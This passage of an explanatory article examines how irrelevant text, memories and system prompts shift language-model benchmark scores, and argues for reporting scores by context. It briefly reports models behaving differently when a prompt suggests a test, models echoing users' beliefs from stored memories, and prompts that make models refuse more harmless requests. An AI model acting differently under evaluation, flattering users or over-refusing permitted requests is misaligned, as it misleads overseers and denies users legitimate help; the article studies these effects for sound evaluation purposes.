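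Entrainment probably doesn't cause all of the errors. Switching off the shared heads recovered an average of only 3.8 of the 16.8 points lost. One model, the base version of Gemma 2 9B, lowered that average because it fell from 61.5% to 7.8% and hardly recovered. The other five models recovered nearly half of their loss. The last row is harder to interpret because removing almost all the entrainment also damaged the models. It raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it lowered their scores when the sentence was absent.

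Larger models can be better at resisting false claims in a prompt but more inclined to repeat meaningless words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost a false answer got from appearing in the prompt fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost for a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A boost of 1.97 multiplies a word's odds by about 7, which still leaves most random words very unlikely.

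Liu and Chu found a different pattern in newer models. As model size increased, entrainment by true sentences fell slightly, but entrainment by false ones rose slightly. They scored whole sentences instead of single words, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study tested a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so the trends may not hold for the largest current models.

### Attention drawn to constraints

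Entrainment concerns words that the model might repeat. Qi and colleagues suspected a different problem, that constraints drew too much of the model's attention. They looked for it in the failures behind SustainScore, their test with constraints that the model had already met.

To measure this, Qi and colleagues found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention at each step of the response. They calculated the constraints' share of those tokens and divided it by the constraints' share of the whole text. If constraints make up 20% of the text but 30% of the high-attention tokens, the score is 1.5. Without this division, longer constraints would score higher just because they contain more tokens. The researchers then averaged the scores across the heads in the model's last four layers.

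Across seven models, attention to the constraints was higher at most steps in responses that failed a mathematics problem than in successful ones, and the gap grew towards the end of the response. This correlation could have several explanations. Extra attention to the constraints might disrupt the calculation, or a model that is already failing to solve the problem might return to the constraints more often. Some problems may also have constraints that are harder to combine with the solution.

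The gap comes late in the solution, which gives some reason to doubt the first interpretation. Attention at the end can't cause an arithmetic mistake in the middle. It could more easily explain correct solutions that end with an answer in the wrong form.

The explanation predicts that reducing attention to the constraints would restore some correct answers. Qi and colleagues did not try this, so their study lacks the causal evidence that switching off heads provides for entrainment. They tested the five types of constraint separately. Their smaller models still solved 77% of the tasks with only a length or keyword constraint, and 85% with only a constraint on structure. A model has to keep track of a word count while it writes, so this result fits the idea of competing demands, but it doesn't show that the demands compete for attention.

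### Less reasoning and fewer checks

Irrelevant text can also make a model stop reasoning sooner. In *Reasoning Shift* (first released in April 2026), Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, each both alone and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labeled as old data.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
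|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by about 18%, and much longer irrelevant text shortened it by about 50%.

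Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without the plays, on Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell mostly on problems that were medium or hard for the models without the added text. That makes sense if the missing reasoning is mostly checking, since easy problems need less checking.

The responses support this interpretation. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens before stating its first possible answer, but 36% fewer after that. The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. Qwen3-32B occasionally mentioned *Coriolanus*, dismissed it as irrelevant and carried on with the problem.

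Rodionov and colleagues also tested directly whether irrelevant text makes a model stop reasoning earlier. They took responses in which Qwen3-32B had almost finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. It ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no added text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "wait" and "but" less than half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the earlier stops. The model also reported higher confidence in the same partial solutions when the irrelevant text was present.

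This is good causal evidence that irrelevant text shortens reasoning, but not that shorter reasoning causes the wrong answers. To test whether it does, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of responses the model had written with the plays in the prompt. They then let the model continue, with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed.

| Model | After Shakespeare | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed | Problem alone from the start |
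|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

An extra check at the end, done without the plays, recovered nearly all the accuracy Gemma had lost. It recovered only six problems for Qwen, or 1.5 of the 6.7 points lost, so much of Qwen's loss seems to come from something the check doesn't repair.

Training a model to reason for longer gave a similar result. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on examples with irrelevant text. After training, its reasoning on MATH-500 was almost as long with the plays added as without them, but adding them still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before training. Adding a long history of unrelated chat lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before training, even though the model now reasoned for much longer with the chat present.

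Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower scores much. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% less reasoning on GPQA Diamond after one unrelated exchange, but its score fell only 0.9 points. It had probably been doing more checking than those questions needed. The study doesn't explain what inside the model makes it stop sooner.

### A small push on close calls

The explanation that best fits a stable average with many flips is that irrelevant text slightly shifts the balance between possible answers. In August 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured this in four small models that take both images and text. The models answered yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The decision margin is

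m = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes", and a margin near zero is a close call. Suppose that irrelevant text lowers every margin by 1.05. In the table, the third column shows the result of this constant shift. The last column uses the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether objects appear in images:

margin with text ≈ 0.55 × margin without text − 1.05.

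| Answer without the text | Margin without the text | After a constant shift | After the fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, confidently | +3.00 | +1.95 (yes) | +0.60 (yes) |
| Yes, fairly confidently | +1.50 | +0.45 (yes) | −0.23 (no) |
| Yes, barely | +0.40 | −0.65 (no) | −0.83 (no) |
| No, barely | −0.40 | −1.45 (no) | −1.27 (no) |
| No, confidently | −3.00 | −4.05 (no) | −2.70 (no) |

The constant shift flips only the close "yes". If that answer was right, the model loses a point, and if it was wrong, the model gains one. A shift in one direction can therefore produce both gains and losses and leave the average almost unchanged. On MME, a broader image test, 9.0% of LLaVA's answers changed after the irrelevant text was added, but its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

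The fitted change also shrinks the margins, which can't flip an answer by itself but lets the shift flip answers with larger initial margins. A "yes" now stays "yes" only if its initial margin is above 1.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.91, which is roughly 87% confidence if "yes" and "no" are the only options.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin shrinks because the added text draws attention away from the original evidence. If the added text takes 45% of the attention, the original evidence keeps 55% of its influence, and the rest of the margin depends on the content of the added text. This calculation assumes that the model scores the original tokens as before and that the margin changes in proportion to attention. The researchers say it is not a full causal explanation.

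The formula still made useful predictions. Answers flipped most often where the original margin was small. In a separate test with LLaVA, irrelevant text lowered accuracy on POPE from 86.1% to 78.0%, and reversing the formula on new questions raised it to 84.6%. A formula fitted to POPE also worked on three other benchmarks. These results show that the distortion is regular and partly reversible, but they are weaker causal evidence than switching off heads, because the correction is applied after the answer is produced and doesn't change the process that produced it.

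The wording around the irrelevant text also affected answers. Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on MME when the prompt said that the passage was possibly related to the image, compared with 4.3% without that claim. Some of the additional changes may be a reasonable response to a misleading prompt.

### Can these explanations account for the pseudo-words?

Entrainment doesn't easily explain the effect of the pseudo-words, because they contain no plausible answers. It can make a model more likely to write "vorib", but that wouldn't make it choose 19 over 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying from the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Copying could still contribute a little, since Niu and colleagues found that random words slightly lowered the correct answer's score in most of the models they tested.

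Attention to constraints can't explain these flips either, because the pseudo-words contain no constraints. The flips could still occur because the added text takes attention from the question, but the pseudo-word study didn't measure attention.

Shorter reasoning also doesn't explain the flipped answers in general, because most of the models flipped answers without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-4.1 flipped some answers on MMLU-Pro even though its replies became slightly longer after the pseudo-words were added, from an average of 304 tokens to 326. At GPT-5.5's high reasoning setting, the length of its reasoning barely changed, from 522 tokens to 516.

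A shift in margins fits better because it doesn't require the added text to mean anything. It can also explain why different models flip on different questions, since the questions on which the top answers are nearly tied vary by model. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between the question-by-question changes of two closely related models, the base version of Gemma 4 12B and the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version was also less stable, losing 40.7 points on its worst tenth of questions compared with 24.5 for the base version. The text and the questions were the same, so training must have changed which answers were vulnerable.

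But the pseudo-words must affect some questions more than others, so the simplest version of this explanation is wrong for text models. Zhang and colleagues simulated what would happen if the pseudo-words changed GPT-5.4's log odds of being correct by the same amount on every question. In the simulations, the model's initial uncertainty had almost no correlation with the size of the change (between −0.02 and 0.04), whereas the correlation in the real data was 0.21.

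This result doesn't rule out the pattern seen in the image models, which are pushed towards a particular answer whether or not it is correct. A push towards "no", for example, helps when "no" is correct and hurts when it isn't. The equivalent is less clear for an open question, such as which football team came second in its group.

A model chooses each token separately, so in a long answer, one close choice early on can change everything that follows. This may be why a model can fail a question as easy as 22 ÷ 2 + 9. A direct test would measure a text model's margins at each step and check whether they predict which answers will flip, and in which direction.

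## What a benchmark score says about a deployed model

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. It was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in scores, so the company shipped the change on April 16. Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, and its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

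The length limit on text between steps mattered to users, who had to read the messages, but it didn't change which code was correct. It may still have changed how the model worked out its code. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit could have removed useful reasoning.

The 3% drop is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether the drop is in percentage points. A broad set of evaluations will often include one small drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models' scores drop together, though the models presumably attempted the same tasks, so the two results may not be independent. The case is better evidence that weeks of testing can miss a harmful line.

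Two other changes had made Claude Code worse. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The bug removed relevant context, and users noticed that Claude had become forgetful. None of the three changes affected the API, which developers use to call the model directly. A benchmark run through the API in those weeks would have given the usual score while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

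### The argument for reporting scores by context

People often read a benchmark score as a forecast of how well a model will work in a product. The case against reading a single score that way has three premises:

1. A deployed model nearly always answers under added context that benchmark runs leave out.
2. That context can change the model's results.
3. The change differs between models, so no fixed correction can turn a benchmark score into a deployed one.

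Anyone reporting a benchmark score to inform deployment should state what context the model was given and include results under other contexts. This assumes that the extra results are worth the effort of producing them, which someone could reasonably deny.

### Context that test runs leave out

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that outsiders have extracted from such assistants, which suggest that the assistants usually put stored facts into the prompt at the start of each conversation. A prompt that asks how many pens Mara has left may therefore also include the user's diet, job title and political opinions.

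Benchmark runs also include added context, but often a kind that products lack, such as an instruction to reply with only a number. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that two benchmarks with the same score format sometimes rank models more similarly than two meant to measure the same ability, so the way answers are requested is evidently part of what a benchmark measures.

The first premise has exceptions. A developer can send a bare question through an API, and the makers of some models, including DeepSeek-R1, recommend leaving the system prompt empty. Some agent benchmarks also run models in a product's own harness, as SkillsBench did with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The premise is most likely to hold for consumer assistants and for company products with their own long prompts.

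### System prompts in IFEval++ and PersistBench

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built IFEval++, a harder version of IFEval. Each of its 541 cases has ten versions: the original, three rewordings, three with an extra constraint that doesn't conflict with the others, and three with changed details, such as a different word count. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model passes all ten versions. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the originals but passed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases.

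Most of that fall comes from the stricter standard. If a model passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5 did better than this because its failures clustered on the same cases.

Comparing extra constraints with rewording shows the effect of added context more clearly. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, and the original and all three versions with an extra constraint in 86.5%. These figures are comparable because both require four passes and Dong and colleagues graded only the original constraints. The extra constraints lowered the pass rate by about 4 points more than rewording did, much like the gap that Qi and colleagues found between constraints and paraphrases.

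Dong and colleagues then tried six system prompts: the default, three personas, a Python programmer, and one that encouraged the model to follow instructions. The default tended to do best. Some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and the encouraging prompt didn't help.

The 8.2% is the worst of several comparisons, and reliable@10 magnifies small changes. If a model passes each version 96.5% of the time, again independently, it will pass all ten in about 70% of cases. If a persona lowers the rate for each version to 95.3%, that share drops to about 62%, so a loss of 1.2 points in ordinary accuracy becomes a loss of about 8 points in reliable@10.

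PersistBench gives some evidence against the second premise. Its main test measures whether stored memories lead a model to bring unrelated facts into an answer, or to agree with the user's beliefs when the question calls for an objective reply. A third set of questions checks whether the model uses helpful memories. To see whether the rest of the system prompt affected the results, Pulipaka and colleagues tested five models with prompts based on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They found no systematic effect. The table shows five of the fifteen failure rates they compared.

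| Model | Failure | ChatGPT-style prompt | Gemini-style prompt | Claude-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Agrees with the user's belief | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees with the user's belief | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Brings in an unrelated memory | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Brings in an unrelated memory | 62% | 52% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Doesn't fully use a helpful memory | 2% | 4% | 12% |

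Each figure comes from 50 samples, so Claude's 12-point increase is only six samples. Gemini had no room to get worse under another prompt. The Gemini-style and Claude-style prompts were shortened versions of general-purpose prompts. The experiment is good evidence that replacing one general assistant prompt with another has no large, consistent effect on these failures, but much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a persona or a company's own rules.

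The memories themselves had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced each sample's memories with another sample's, the failure rate on the questions about beliefs fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. In a separate test without memories, five models had an average failure rate of about 30%. The questions were the same throughout, so the added context caused most of the failures.

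Ordinary users would probably see much lower failure rates than these, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a sample as failed if any of three responses was bad. Still, the second premise is only that context can change results, and here it clearly did.

### Invalid answers and bad judgment in Augur

A prompt can also lower a score by leaving out something the model needs to answer in the right form. Augur, a system from PayPal's AI group, predicts how people will react to a change in a product or policy and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, tested a version of Qwen3-32B that they had trained further for this task. The model got 73% of 11 cases right with the application's own prompt and 0% with a generic one.

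The generic prompt led models to recommend actions outside the list, such as "delay_release" and "rollback". A person might well accept "delay_release" as "delay", so the 0% score is almost useless as a measure of the model's judgment. But software that expects one of five words would reject the answer, so a product that used the generic prompt would not work.

The two kinds of failure are easy to separate:

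accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers.

On the full test of 50 cases, with the application's prompt, a trained version of the small Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 valid answers, of which 3 were right. It scored 6% overall and 20% among valid answers, and since guessing among five actions would also give 20%, both its format and its judgment were poor. A trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 50% overall, below the untrained model's 54%, but 57% among its 44 valid answers. The 57% might overstate its judgment, since the cases with valid answers may have been easier.

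Invalid answers only partly explain the results in Augur. The application's prompt listed the five actions but didn't properly define them. Khedar and colleagues added a definition of each action and an instruction not to hedge, then reran the 50 cases.

| Model | Actions undefined | Actions defined | Score shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% | +34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% | +24 |
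| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% | +28 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 62% | 78% | +16 |

Without the definitions, Sonnet recommended "mitigate" in 36 of the 50 cases, although that was the right answer in only ten. With them, it recommended "mitigate" in 16. The definitions are relevant context, and a competent person would have needed them too. The first column therefore measures both how well each model guessed what the researchers meant and how well it judged the cases.

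### Whether one correction could fit every model

The Augur results also support the third premise, because the same addition helped some models twice as much as others. The trained Qwen model beat all three commercial models by a statistically significant margin when the actions were undefined, but didn't differ significantly from any of them when the actions were defined. Someone choosing a model from the first column alone would probably have chosen Qwen, but the second column gives little reason to prefer it.

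The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. The test has only 50 cases, and the researchers labeled the correct actions themselves, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models under test. Opus also scored 80% instead of 68% in a later session under nominally the same conditions, a difference half as large as the gain from the definitions.

Other results also show that the same added context can affect models differently. In Dong and colleagues' test, one persona made Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Pseudo-words lowered Mistral Large 3's GPQA score by 3.0 points and raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 8.5.

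The Claude Code case is a partial counterexample, since the length limit lowered two models' scores by the same 3%. A single correction might sometimes work for closely related models, but Anthropic doesn't intend to rely on that. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever Claude Code's system prompt changes, and to give instructions written for one model only to that model.

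### When a safety score moves

With a safety test, even the direction of a score change can be hard to interpret. A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities in a study of 13 models. They wrote system prompts for eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail.

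Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

measures its reluctance to refuse. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

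The average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts. The changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve d′.

Changing only c for a model with a d′ of 2.36, a typical value in the study, shows how this affects a score.

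| Emphasis of the system prompt | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 0.553 | 73% | 4% |
| Refusing | 0.302 | 81% | 7% |

A benchmark of only harmful requests would show an 8-point improvement, even though the model would be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and would refuse more harmless questions. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with the results for both kinds of request and the prompt used.

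The study is less informative about the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt because of the cost, while the ten open-weight models answered 850. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample of 105. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that each of their prompts emphasized a single priority, whereas deployed systems combine many.

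### Objections to reporting by context

For the most part, irrelevant text barely changes frontier models' average scores. When Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. Someone choosing between two models that are 20 points apart can safely ignore changes of that size. But production prompts rarely contain only irrelevant text, and relevant text can have a much larger effect. The definitions in Augur changed strong models' scores by 24 points or more. A steady average can also hide losses on the few kinds of question that a product depends on. Anthropic thought a 3% drop on one evaluation justified an immediate change.

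One model may serve thousands of products, and stored memories make the prompt different for every user, so no set of tests can cover every deployment context. But a company knows its own system prompt and can test the model with it. A model's developer can also test a few standard contexts, so that customers would know how far to trust the plain score. If four contexts give scores within a point of each other, the plain score is a reasonable starting point. If the scores differ by ten points, customers should run their own tests before relying on it. Testing standard contexts can still miss the one line that matters, as Anthropic's first round of testing did.

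For some purposes, a capability test should look for the best score. When evaluators test whether a malicious user could get dangerous help from a model, a weak prompt gives false reassurance because that user can try better ones. NAAIMES guidance says that graders should apply the same standard to every model, but that evaluators may need to adapt the prompt to each model when they want to know what it can do.

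A model's best score comes from a particular context and shouldn't be mistaken for typical performance, so a developer interested in both needs two scores. Because evaluators find the best score by trying different prompts, they need to guard against luck. NAAIMES suggests exploring prompts on two to five questions, tuning them on about 70–80% of the set, and reporting results only from the untouched remainder. To measure typical performance, it suggests making the prompt and style of interaction as close to real conditions as is practical.

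Models sometimes behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and NAAIMES treats this as a threat to any conclusion about real use. A realistic production prompt might also reduce this problem by removing some of those cues, though it is unlikely to remove them all.

**Extra runs cost money.** This is the strongest of the four objections. Because of cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth have few results for frontier models, and Pulipaka and colleagues shortened the extra system prompts they tested. A test with few questions can reliably detect only large shifts, so a cheap comparison can miss the changes a company most needs to catch.

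A company can reduce the cost of testing by concentrating on the contexts it uses. It could run every question with the plain prompt and its production prompt, and test other contexts only when it changes models or rewrites the prompt. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

### What the guidance and the EU code ask for

NIST's draft guide is voluntary, and it addresses organizations that deploy models as well as developers and outside evaluators.

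The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, prompt templates, settings and scoring configuration, and report results with a measure of uncertainty. Evaluations of agents are outside its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Added context matters most for agents, since skill files, tool outputs and records of earlier steps can enter their prompts.

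The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which are those that pose systemic risk.

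Several parts of that chapter bear on context:

- The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that risk assessment should include, as far as a provider can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software around the model.
- Model evaluations must have external validity, which NAAIMES explains as whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. They must also be reproducible.
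- Methods for drawing out a model's abilities must suit both the people who might misuse it and its expected use. This is how the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the requirement.
- A provider's description of how its model should behave must include the system prompt.

The last requirement is hard to apply when one model has many system prompts. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* raises this problem and argues that the description is meant to help the EU's AI Office judge a provider's safety measures. It proposes checking whether the provider has included the prompts for all of its own systems that use the model. Even with a complete set of prompts, the AI Office would not have the model's score under each one.

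*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) raises a broader concern about rules of this kind. It reviews 287 papers and finds contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. The EU code and a US executive order on AI in the federal government both treat these prompts as something officials can inspect and constrain, but a prompt shows what its author wanted, not necessarily what the model will do. Benchmark evidence supports this concern. Anthropic's length limit was meant to shorten messages, but it also made the code worse.

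### What evaluators disclose

Published results usually omit much of the information recommended in the guidance. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the temperature or the limit on response length.

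Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the developers' records included 0.0% of these details and the outsiders' records included 16.6%. Some of the missing information may be in appendices or code that the collection process didn't capture, so the figures describe the public records better than they describe what evaluators know. Even so, readers who rely on those records have much the same difficulty comparing two scores.

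Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Reuel and colleagues can't attribute those differences to prompts in particular, because reports often omit the settings that would explain them.

The documents that companies publish with new models tend to include more detail about testing effort than about prompts. The Future of Life Institute compared the disclosures of eight companies in November 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in the cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts per question in some of the tests on biological and other weapons. These details help a reader judge how hard Anthropic tried to get a high score, but not how the model would perform under a customer's system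 prompt.

According to Neumann and colleagues, most providers keep their products' system prompts confidential, although some publish them. Providers can also change these prompts at short notice. For example, a length limit in Claude Code's prompt lasted four days. A published prompt therefore needs a date, and a score measured with it applies only until the next revision.

### A report format

A useful report can fit on a page, with the full prompts in an attached file. The next two tables use the example of a company that wants a model to answer questions about its stock. **Every entry and number in them is invented.**

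| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model M, version 3.1, through the developer's API, November 2, 2026 |
| Questions | 1,000 stock-control problems, with one answer per question in each run |
| Exact prompts | The full text of every prompt, in an attached file |
| Harness's ordinary prompt | "Show your working, then write 'Answer:' and a number." |
| Settings | Temperature 1, medium reasoning, at most 4,000 tokens per response |
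| Grading | Takes the number after the last "Answer:", and counts a response without one as invalid and wrong |
| Prices | $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output |

The company runs the questions six times. Two runs use only the ordinary prompt. The other four each add about 2,000 tokens: a guide to counting stock (relevant); the company's production prompt, which contains part of that guide along with rules on tone and length (mixed); the prompt of a hotel-booking assistant (irrelevant); and plain prose about gardens (the length-matched control).

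| Added context | Accuracy | Score shift in points (95% interval) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Invalid answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | | | | 12 | $3.50 |
| None, repeated | 79.8% | −0.2 (−1.7 to +1.3) | 32 | 30 | 13 | $3.50 |
| Relevant: stock guide | 86.2% | +6.2 (+4.1 to +8.3) | 28 | 90 | 10 | $7.50 |
| Mixed: production prompt | 82.2% | +2.2 (−0.2 to +4.6) | 62 | 84 | 31 | $6.70 |
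| Irrelevant: hotel prompt | 77.6% | −2.4 (−4.4 to −0.4) | 66 | 42 | 27 | $7.50 |
| Length control: garden prose | 79.4% | −0.6 (−2.3 to +1.1) | 40 | 34 | 12 | $7.50 |

The intervals come from Miller's formula for paired runs. With several answers per question, a fuller statistical model may do better. NIST demonstrated one on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

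Rerunning the benchmark with nothing added flipped 62 answers by chance, so the 74 flips with the garden prose are weak evidence that length matters here. The stock guide raised accuracy by 6.2 points, and prose of the same length did not, so the guide's content almost certainly explains the gain.

The production prompt is the most important row for the company. Its score shifted by only +2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, but 62 answers went from right to wrong, about twice as many as in the repeated run, and invalid answers rose from 12 to 31. Recovering the 19 extra invalid answers would add at most 1.9 points of accuracy, and the production prompt would still score below the full guide.

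The model scored 1.8 points lower with the hotel prompt than with the garden prose, which suggests that irrelevant instructions do some harm beyond the effect of their length. The table doesn't show whether the difference is significant, so the company would have to compare the two runs question by question to find out.

The company's next step would be to remove lines from the production prompt one at a time, as Anthropic did, starting with the rules on length and format. It might also add the rest of the stock guide.

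All six runs cost $36.20, about ten times as much as the single run needed for an ordinary score. That amount is trivial for short questions, but running a benchmark at ten times the usual cost could be too expensive when an agent works on each task for an hour. The company could get much of the benefit from three runs, which together cost $13.70: the plain prompt, a repeat of it and the production prompt.
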